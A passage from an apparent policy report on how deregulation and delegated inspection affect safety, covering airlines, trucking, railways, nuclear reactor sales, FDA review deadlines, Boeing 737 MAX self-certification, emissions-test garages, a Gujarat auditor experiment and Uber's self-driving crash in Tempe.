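| All accidents, adjusted for other differences, established = 100 (Evans) | 100 | 44 |

By the first measure, new airlines were more than 13 times as dangerous as established ones. But the estimate rests on only three fatal accidents, at three of the 19 airlines. With so few accidents, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate. Even at a fifth, the risk of death would have been about 1 in 4 million, still worse than at the established airlines. Chance could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it unless the established airlines had also been unusually lucky.

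The accident rate for new airlines also depends on which airlines are counted as new. Researchers counted World Airways as new because it began scheduled interstate flights after deregulation, although it had flown charter passengers for years. It had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, a rate of more than 51 per million flights. Some studies also count Pacific Southwest as new, although it had flown within California since 1948.

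Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. Evans, who studied 105 airlines, found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones and thought closer scrutiny by regulators might explain it. New airlines seem to do worse on fatal accidents, perhaps because experience matters more in an emergency than in ordinary operations. Consistent with this, Rose's 1990 study found that airlines that had flown more miles had clearly fewer fatal accidents, but that experience made little difference to the total number of accidents.

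If Barnett and Higgins's estimates are correct, an average risk of 1 in 7.4 million implies that new airlines made about 5 percent of the flights and accounted for about 40 percent of the total risk of death. The industry as a whole could still become much safer because the established airlines, which made the other 95 percent of flights, had improved so much. Barnett and Higgins concluded that flying would have become safer still without the newcomers. McKenzie objected that they had assumed, without evidence, that competition did nothing to make the established airlines safer.

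The effect of falling profits on accidents could go unnoticed in the same way. If deregulation had permanently cut every airline's margin by 7.6 percentage points, Rose's main estimate implies about 8 percent more accidents than there would otherwise have been. An accident rate that fell by 54 percent, from 100 to 46, would then have fallen to about 43 without the loss of profits. Nobody could see that difference in the national figures, so competition may have made some airlines less careful even though the accident rate fell.

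### Trucking and railways

Trucking is a harder test, because a new firm needs little more than a truck and a driver. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it much easier to get a licence for interstate trucking and gave companies more freedom to set their rates. By 1990 more than 40,000 companies held licences, over twice as many as in 1980.

Deaths in crashes involving large trucks nevertheless fell by about a third per mile that trucks drove during the 1980s. Deaths per mile on all American roads fell by slightly more, so safer roads and cars may explain most of the improvement. Safety rules also became stricter. From 1982 Congress paid states to inspect trucks at the roadside, and in 1986 it ordered national licence standards for truck drivers. Competition did not cancel out these improvements, but trucking might have become even safer without it. Congress continued to worry about inexperienced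 companies, and in 1999 it ordered a safety review of every new interstate trucking company within 18 months of starting business.

Railways had a similar record for a different reason. Vicki Bier and colleagues describe their case in *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency responsible for reactor safety. After deregulation, railways could abandon routes that lost money, and their finances improved. Like the American banks that gained freedom to open branches, they had more to spend and more to lose. They raised yearly investment in track maintenance fivefold and cut their workforce by half. Safety improved in many respects, especially where it depended on the condition of the track.

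However, the staff cuts also created risks, and federal investigators named fatigue and inadequate staffing as contributing factors in major rail accidents. Bier and colleagues also reported concerns that railways were under-reporting safety problems, which would make the official improvement look larger than it was. The federal railway safety agency had also become more active at about the same time, much as the FAA had with commuter airlines.

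### Why a reactor's owner wants to keep it running

Nuclear power is more like the chemical plant at the start of this report, because its worst accidents harm people who live nearby. For decades, regulated utilities owned all American reactors. State officials set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility bought or generated more expensive power elsewhere and usually passed the cost on to its customers.

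In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, by Davis and Wolfram, describes how almost half of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices. These companies earned nothing from a reactor when it was not running.

A reactor's costs make this a strong incentive. Davis and Wolfram put the fuel cost of nuclear power at about $7 per megawatt-hour, compared with a typical wholesale price of $60. Most other costs, such as salaries, stay the same whether the reactor runs or not. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor stops for three days, the owner loses $53 on each of 72,000 megawatt-hours, or about $3.8 million. The owner therefore has reason to spend up to that amount to prevent one such stoppage, even if it would put nobody outside the plant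 in danger.

Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and the merging of reactors into fewer companies were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency. The gain came mainly from fewer and shorter shutdowns and amounted to more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

More output could have come at the expense of safety if owners had hurried repairs or ignored warnings. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested for this by difference-in-differences, comparing reactors that utilities had sold with those that they had kept. In a summary of the study, Hausman reports a fall in each of four measures at the reactors that changed hands:

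| Measure | What it captures | Change after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | Fell |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | Fell |
| Escalated enforcement | The NRC's more serious actions against rule-breaking | Fell |
| Radiation exposure | Doses received by workers | Fell |

Hausman calls the individual estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare. Still, she found under several methods that these events became rarer, even though reactors ran for more hours. She attributes this to better maintenance, which prevents both lost output and accidents, so an owner who improves maintenance to raise output also gains some safety.

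The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect of a sale became much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's results concern only one of Hausman's four measures, and they do not show that safety got worse. The safest reading is close to that of Hausman's 2011 working paper, which says that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased".

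An owner who loses more than $1 million for each day of stoppage has reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to put off inspections that require a shutdown. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which still belonged to a utility group, persuaded the NRC to let it postpone such an inspection for several weeks. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Because the reactor had kept producing power while the damage grew, the danger would not have shown up in a count of unplanned shutdowns.

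### Disasters that cost more than the owner can lose

Profits from running a reactor give its owner no reason to care about damage outside the plant. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, limits what the owner must pay for such damage. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, explain how the act worked at the time. Private insurance covered the first $160 million of compensation. All the reactor owners in the country covered the next $500 million or so, each paying up to $5 million per reactor after an accident. Neither the owner nor the reactor's builders and suppliers had to pay for damage above about $660 million.

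The owner of the damaged reactor paid no more into the second fund than the other reactors' owners. Private premiums varied with a plant's safety record, but only from 20 percent below to 30 percent above the average of about $800,000 a year.

A nuclear plant's owner may receive only a small part of the benefit of a precaution. Dubin and Rothwell assume a 0.03 percent yearly chance of a serious accident and a safety system that cuts it to 0.027 percent. Suppose an accident would cost the owner $2 billion in cleanup and lost power and do $10 billion of damage to others. Each year the system would save the owner an expected 0.00003 × $2 billion, or $60,000, and save everyone else $300,000. The owner's $5 million share of the second fund would add only $150 to the owner's expected savings. If the system cost $200,000 a year, its total benefit would be well above its cost, but the owner would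 not buy it without a rule.

Dubin and Rothwell used a fuller model to estimate how soon owners would install safety equipment that the NRC had required without a deadline. Under the law of 1987, an average owner would wait 3.8 years. If Congress raised the maximum payment from $5 million to $65 million for all owners, the wait would fall only to about 3.6 years. If owners who had installed the equipment also paid 30 percent less, it would fall to 1.65 years. As with the Texas oil drillers, a price that depended on each firm's own risk would have a much larger effect than a higher price for everyone. These estimates come from a model with assumed costs, not from observing what owners did. Congress has since raised the total available to about $16 billion, but owners still pay the same amount per reactor after an accident, whatever their safety records.

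Hausman acknowledges that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. She uses smaller events as a proxy, assuming that they rise and fall with that risk. That assumption is reasonable for a worn pump but less so for a flaw like the one at Davis-Besse. She argues that strict safety rules remain necessary because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Owners' incentive to avoid lost output also depends partly on the NRC, because some of the costliest stoppages happen when it orders an unsafe plant to close. NRC oversight matters even more for a plant near the end of its life, because the plant's remaining franchise value may be too small to make repairs worthwhile for the owner.

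### A utility that cut costs before competition arrived

Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, is the main American counterexample to the optimistic view. In the 1990s it still sold power at regulated prices but expected competition. In a later book about the company, Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue that its managers held down spending on the reactors to prepare for that competition and accepted a greater risk of a forced shutdown.

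By the spring of 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut down, and the NRC would not let them restart until the company corrected a long list of problems. Two stayed closed for more than two years and the third never restarted. In 1999 Northeast Utilities companies pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC about the training of reactor operators, and paid $10 million.

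The case fits the theory that an announcement can change behaviour before the rules change, although this firm cut precautions to produce more cheaply rather than because its licence had lost its value. It also shows that the prospect of lost output can fail to deter risk-taking. The stoppages cost the company far more than it had saved, but the possibility of such losses had not kept its managers from taking the risk.

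Millstone also complicates Hausman's comparison. If utilities neglected their reactors while they waited for competition, the reactors' records would have been unusually bad just before the sale, and some of the later improvement would be recovery. A comparison that started earlier would then show a smaller benefit from deregulation. One company's record is not enough to establish how common such neglect was, and most utilities did not end up with three closed reactors.

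### What the NRC's advisers expected

Bier and colleagues wrote their report when utilities had only begun to sell reactors. The NRC had asked them to look for possible harm, so they studied American airlines and railways and the British nuclear industry, all of which had already been through economic deregulation. They left out trucking because it was less centralised and used simpler technology. They warned in particular about financial pressure, staff cuts, greater use of contractors, and mergers between companies with different attitudes to safety. They also thought the size and speed of the changes would make safety harder to manage.

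The expected mergers took place, and the three largest companies soon controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity. Hausman's figures did not show the general decline in safety that many people had feared. Although Bier and colleagues had listed dangers, they had also written that competition was compatible with safety, especially where safety and productivity go together. They had noticed that British managers paid more attention to equipment reliability once they faced competition. The results of the American sales fit that part of the NRC report well.

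Their other warnings are harder to check, because they concern weaknesses that may not interrupt production. In Britain, inspectors worried that staff cuts had left nuclear companies too dependent on contractors and without knowledge that only long-serving employees had. A reactor can run smoothly for years without that knowledge, because its staff may need it only in an emergency. British reactors had received large subsidies in the first years after privatisation, which may have spared them deeper cuts.

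According to the report, the FAA lost staff and money around the time of airline deregulation and later found it had too few people for the extra work, while Britain's nuclear inspectorate expected more work and hired in advance. The inspectorate later required reactor operators to get approval before making major organisational changes, such as staff cuts, that could affect safety.

More recent American evidence supports the emphasis on inspectors. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. It estimates that doubling an inspector's experience raises the emergency-training scores of a plant's staff by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it concerns emergency readiness, the part of safety least protected by an owner's interest in keeping the reactor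 running.

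## Faster approvals, self-certification and paid auditors

Inspectors can return to a reactor for as long as it runs, but the most important check on a new medicine or aircraft comes before the first sale. A government can loosen this check by setting deadlines for its examiners, or by letting manufacturers use their own staff or hire auditors instead.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that reviews new products can approve one that does harm or hold back one that would help. Suppose a drug agency receives 50 applications a year, 45 for drugs that work and five for drugs that are dangerous. For each month the agency spends reviewing a drug that works, patients lose a total of 20 years of life. Each dangerous drug it approves takes 3,000 years of life before doctors notice the problem. Reviewers catch two of the five dangerous drugs in six months, four in twelve months, and an average of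 four and a half in eighteen months.

| Length of review | Life-years lost to waiting | Life-years lost to dangerous drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5,400 | 9,000 | 14,400 |
| 12 months | 10,800 | 3,000 | 13,800 |
| 18 months | 16,200 | 1,500 | 17,700 |

The twelve-month review does the least harm of the three. More people die if the agency just orders its staff to finish in six months. But if it hires enough reviewers to do twelve months' work in six, the loss falls to 5,400 + 3,000 = 8,400 life-years, less than in any row of the table. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on whether the agency also gets the staff to meet it.

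The public notices the harm from approving a dangerous drug more than the harm from delaying a useful one. When an approved drug injures people, journalists and politicians ask who let it through, but patients who die waiting for a drug often never learn that it could have saved them. Officials may therefore be more cautious than patients would want, which is the main argument for speeding up approvals. A manufacturer has the opposite bias, because it gains an extra month of sales for each month that approval comes earlier.

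### Drug-review deadlines

In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS protested that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was taking too long to approve treatments. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a fixed date. By 2008 the goal was to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

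The FDA is not legally required to meet these deadlines, but it has good reason to try, because Congress must renew the fees every five years. In 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs. The law brought in both changes from the example, more staff and less time, so its overall effect on safety is hard to predict.

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested whether drugs approved shortly before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, a possible sign that reviewers had cut corners to finish on time. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or if its label gained a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. By this measure, 14 percent of the drugs approved close to a deadline had problems, compared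 with 3 percent of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval close to a deadline would be normal and a poor sign of haste.

Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He released his data and corrected the results. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates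 from almost five to about three.

These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. At the second group's rate, about four of the first group's 88 drugs would have had problems, so the gap is roughly nine drugs in 13 years. With numbers this small, a few more disputed warnings could noticeably change the estimate. Throckmorton's objection remains partly unanswered. Only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected sample count as approved near a deadline, which suggests that the two sides were not counting the same drugs or the same deadlines.

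Haste is the more likely explanation for these problems, but it has not been proven. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them would be approved near the deadline, and they would cause more problems even if nobody had hurried. However, the most difficult drugs should miss the deadline, and the comparison group, which includes those drugs, had fewer problems.

The comparison cannot show whether the 1992 law made medicines more dangerous overall, because every drug in it went through the same system. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) weighed the law's benefits against its harms. They estimated that earlier access to new drugs was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years.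 They call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law was responsible for every one of these withdrawals and that the drugs helped nobody.

Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times the highest estimate of the harm. But the benefit is less certain than it looks, because Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic gains from selling drugs earlier and converted them into years of life, rather than counting patients who survived. Their result therefore depends on how well those gains measure health. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that injured people but stayed on sale with a stronger warning, which Carpenter's count includes.

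The law may have saved many lives even if its deadlines caused some avoidable mistakes. Allowing more time for review could reduce such mistakes while keeping most of the speed. In 2012 the FDA and the industry agreed to start the review clock for novel drugs about two months later, which gave reviewers more time before each deadline.

### How manufacturers came to certify their own aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so for decades it has appointed private engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturers, to make some of these findings for it. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that such delegates did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work.

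Under the older system, the FAA chose the individual engineers and dealt with them directly. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a unit within a company instead. The company picked the unit's members, who reported to company managers. Boeing's unit began work in 2009 and grew to roughly 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA employees oversaw them.

Delegation saves the government money and gives the work to the people who know the aircraft best. But an engineer who finds a fault may delay a product that funds his or her salary, and the manager who wants the product out on time may also decide whether the engineer is promoted.

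In October 2018, Congress sought to increase delegation by requiring the FAA to hand over fully any task it had agreed a company could perform, unless the agency later found a safety reason not to. President Trump signed the law 24 days before the first of two crashes of Boeing's newest airliner, the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which for years had bought only from Boeing, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In the summer of 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967, because this would be much quicker than developing a new aircraft. The 737 MAX was the twelfth version derived from the original 737, according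 to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail surface to bring the nose down. At first the software could move that surface by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but still let it act on a single sensor's reading.

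Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the new one without expensive simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an existing system and did not explain it in the pilots' manual.

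The FAA left the assessment of MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to a unit within Boeing. By the end of 2016 the agency had delegated almost nine in ten of the aircraft's certification plans to that unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. He also found that FAA test pilots knew the software had become more powerful, but key FAA engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

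On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS. The pilots could not keep the nose up, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way six minutes after takeoff, killing another 157, as JURIST recounts in *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Governments then grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States.

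*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the product of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how the aircraft passed its checks. It partly blames competition with Airbus, which led Boeing to save money and keep to a tight schedule. The claim that every employee on the project could see the schedule pressure came from whistleblowers, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

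They also found that Boeing's delegates had sometimes failed to tell the FAA what they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the company's delegates knew of the test, but nobody passed the result to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the delegates who answered said they had experienced possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

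The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it carries less weight than a finding that both parties endorsed. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records, and the inspector general independently confirmed that important information had not reached the right people at the FAA.

Boeing's case is unusual because the grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by leaving out a second sensor reading or simulator training. Limited liability cannot explain a risk so bad for the company's own shareholders. Either managers misjudged the danger, or they cared more about the schedule and their own careers than about a loss that might never come. The chief executive, whom the board removed in December 2019, left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. Northeast Utilities had made a similar mistake when it economised on its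 Millstone reactors. An outside examiner can protect a firm's owners as well as the public from this kind of error, and delegation weakens that protection.

### The defence of delegation

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all certification work itself. Even with that money, it would have to compete with manufacturers for engineers while offering lower pay. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. The safety record supported that view. American airlines flew aircraft that delegates had largely certified, and they had no fatal passenger crashes in the nine years before April 2018, when a broken engine killed a passenger.

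Some of the mistakes were failures of supervision by FAA officials rather than errors by the delegates. Airline Weekly reports that the House investigators accused FAA managers of overruling the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a software fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared the fix. More FAA staff under the same managers might have made the same choice.

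The 737 MAX is only one aircraft, so it cannot show how much delegation raises the risk of a crash. A fair test would compare many designs that the FAA checked itself with similar designs that it left to the manufacturer. Because officials tend to keep the novel and risky parts for themselves, a simple comparison could make delegation look safer than it is. The MAX does provide unusually good evidence of how delegation can go wrong. The delegates depended on Boeing's managers, and the FAA depended on Boeing for the information it needed to decide which parts to check itself.

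Congress addressed both weaknesses in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who serve in a company's certification unit and give them advisers within the agency. Managers who pressure them face fines. Companies must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and the agency must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical features. Manufacturers still select the candidates and pay their salaries.

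An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. This was a manufacturing fault, not an error in certifying the design, but it led the FAA to cap Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month.

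The FAA has since begun to give back some of Boeing's authority. In 2025 it renewed the unit's authorisation for three years and raised the production limit to 42 a month. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This is a cautious way to loosen control, because the FAA can compare the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing finds in similar aircraft. Fewer reported faults in Boeing's weeks would give the agency an early warning that the company may be missing some or not reporting them.

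### When testers compete for customers

Inspectors can depend financially on the people or firms they inspect without being their employees. Many American states require exhaust tests for cars and leave the testing to private garages. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which is worth far more than the test. New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages there can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

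Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the local area. Overall, 93 percent of cars passed. The table shows how much each extra nearby competitor raised that rate.

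| Tests compared | Rise in pass rate per extra competitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| Garages testing for more than a year | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |

Only 7 percent of cars failed, so a 0.09-point increase in the pass rate for each extra competitor means that roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. If the effect is the same for each competitor, it accounts for about 40,000 passes over the four years.

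Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating indirectly, by comparing cars that were easier and harder to manipulate. The test reads faults from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase them beforehand. The computer then needs some driving time to check each system again. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two systems still unchecked, but allowed newer cars only one. Erasing the faults therefore works more often on older cars, and it was on these cars that competition raised the pass rate. Better repairs or healthier cars in busy areas would not easily explain such a sharp difference between older and newer cars.

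Another check used 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or university vans. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise, and if anything fell, when other garages were nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

New garages responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. Forty percent of new entrants stopped testing within a year, and another 34 percent stopped the year after. A garage that expects to close soon has little future profit to protect, so the stronger response fits the theory that low franchise value makes firms careless. But new garages with no competitor nearby were almost one percentage point stricter than established ones. The estimates imply that new garages became more lenient than established ones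 only when they had at least five nearby rivals.

The fixed price may be part of the problem, because garages that cannot compete on price may attract customers by passing cars that should fail, much as banks gave away toasters when they could not compete on interest rates. Bennett and colleagues limit their claim about new entrants to markets where firms cannot compete on price. Letting garages set their own prices might not help, though, because drivers would still prefer a garage that passes their cars. Near the border between the two price zones, the researchers found no clear difference in how garages responded to competition.

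Garages also choose where to open, so busy areas could differ from quiet ones in ways the study could not measure. The sharp change between model years makes this weakness less serious than it would be in a simple comparison. The study covers only private garages, so it gives no direct evidence on whether government-run test centres, where officials can also be lenient or corrupt, would do better overall.

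### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers tested a remedy in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

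These safeguards were not working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but honest measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for some plants. Their sample contained 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance decided which plants stayed in the old system and which moved to a new one with four changes:

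- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones, with the average fee unchanged.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and other particles in chimney smoke, the engineers found 59 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only 7 percent. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant appears to comply without looking unusually clean.

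| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Unannounced checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The auditors' honesty therefore depended largely on how they were hired and paid.

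Six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ) compared with plants in the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, as one would expect given that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

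Because this was a randomized experiment, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the New York comparison or the history of the 737 MAX. The main uncertainty is which part of the remedy worked, since Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, the central fund and the repeat visits as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could still accept a bribe, and one who faced checks but had to win back the same client each year would still gain from a reputation for leniency. They had some evidence from outside the experiment that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

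The trial also tested stricter rules, not looser ones, in one industry where officials already thought the audits were useless. A country with honest auditors might lose less by letting firms choose them. Measuring soot is also simpler than judging the safety of flight software, where an independent engineer cannot repeat the auditor's work in an afternoon. Any law that calls for outside auditors of AI systems will have the same difficulty.

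The Gujarat trial and the FDA's user fees suggest that industry can pay for its own oversight without controlling the result. Drug companies fund much of the FDA's review work, but they cannot choose their reviewer or withhold the fee after a rejection. By contrast, New York's drivers can take their business elsewhere after a failed test, and Boeing's managers could influence the careers of the people who certified its aircraft. A government that uses private examiners to save money can still decide who assigns them and who checks their work. In Gujarat, paying auditors enough to do the work properly cost about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) more per plant each year, plus the cost of the repeat visits.

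## Driverless cars under light rules

Driverless cars are the closest available test of how companies deploy powerful AI under light regulation. The software can kill people who never agreed to share the road with it. Rival companies wanted to be first to market, and some American states used light rules to attract them. The federal government had no safety standard for automated driving, so each state could decide what to require before a company put its cars on public roads.

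Driverless cars are an imperfect test of how deregulation affects risk-taking, because their dangers are easier to see than those of many other uses of AI. A faulty car harms a few people at a time, and the police usually hear about it.

### How Arizona attracted Uber

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered Arizona's agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. According to the Department of Energy's summary of the order, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the main condition was that a licensed driver authorised by the company had to monitor the car from inside or outside it. Companies did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep people safe.

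Since 2014, California had required a permit to test self-driving cars. In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without one. Uber argued that the rule did not apply because its cars still needed a person to watch them, though it advertised them as self-driving. Twenty other companies already had the permit. After a week of talks, California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars and invited the company to apply for a permit, but Uber declined.

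Uber had warned that it might move to places with friendlier rules, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Ducey had been courting the company on social media, and Uber's cars left for Arizona the day after it took them off California's roads. "California may not want you, but we do," Ducey said, according to VOA's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that companies needed "no special permits or licensing".

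California kept its rule, and the industry stayed. By January 2019 the state had issued 62 permits for testing with a person in the car. Arizona's offer mattered most to a company that had refused to apply for a permit. One danger of competition between governments is that the place with the fewest checks may attract the firms that most need them.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

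| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, about 350 feet away |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
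| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car could stop from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds, so an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. But people get worse at monitoring a machine as it becomes more reliable, and the operator had completed this route 73 times with the software in control.

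Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers, so it should have expected this situation.

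Because test software raises false alarms, Uber programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, so that the system could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

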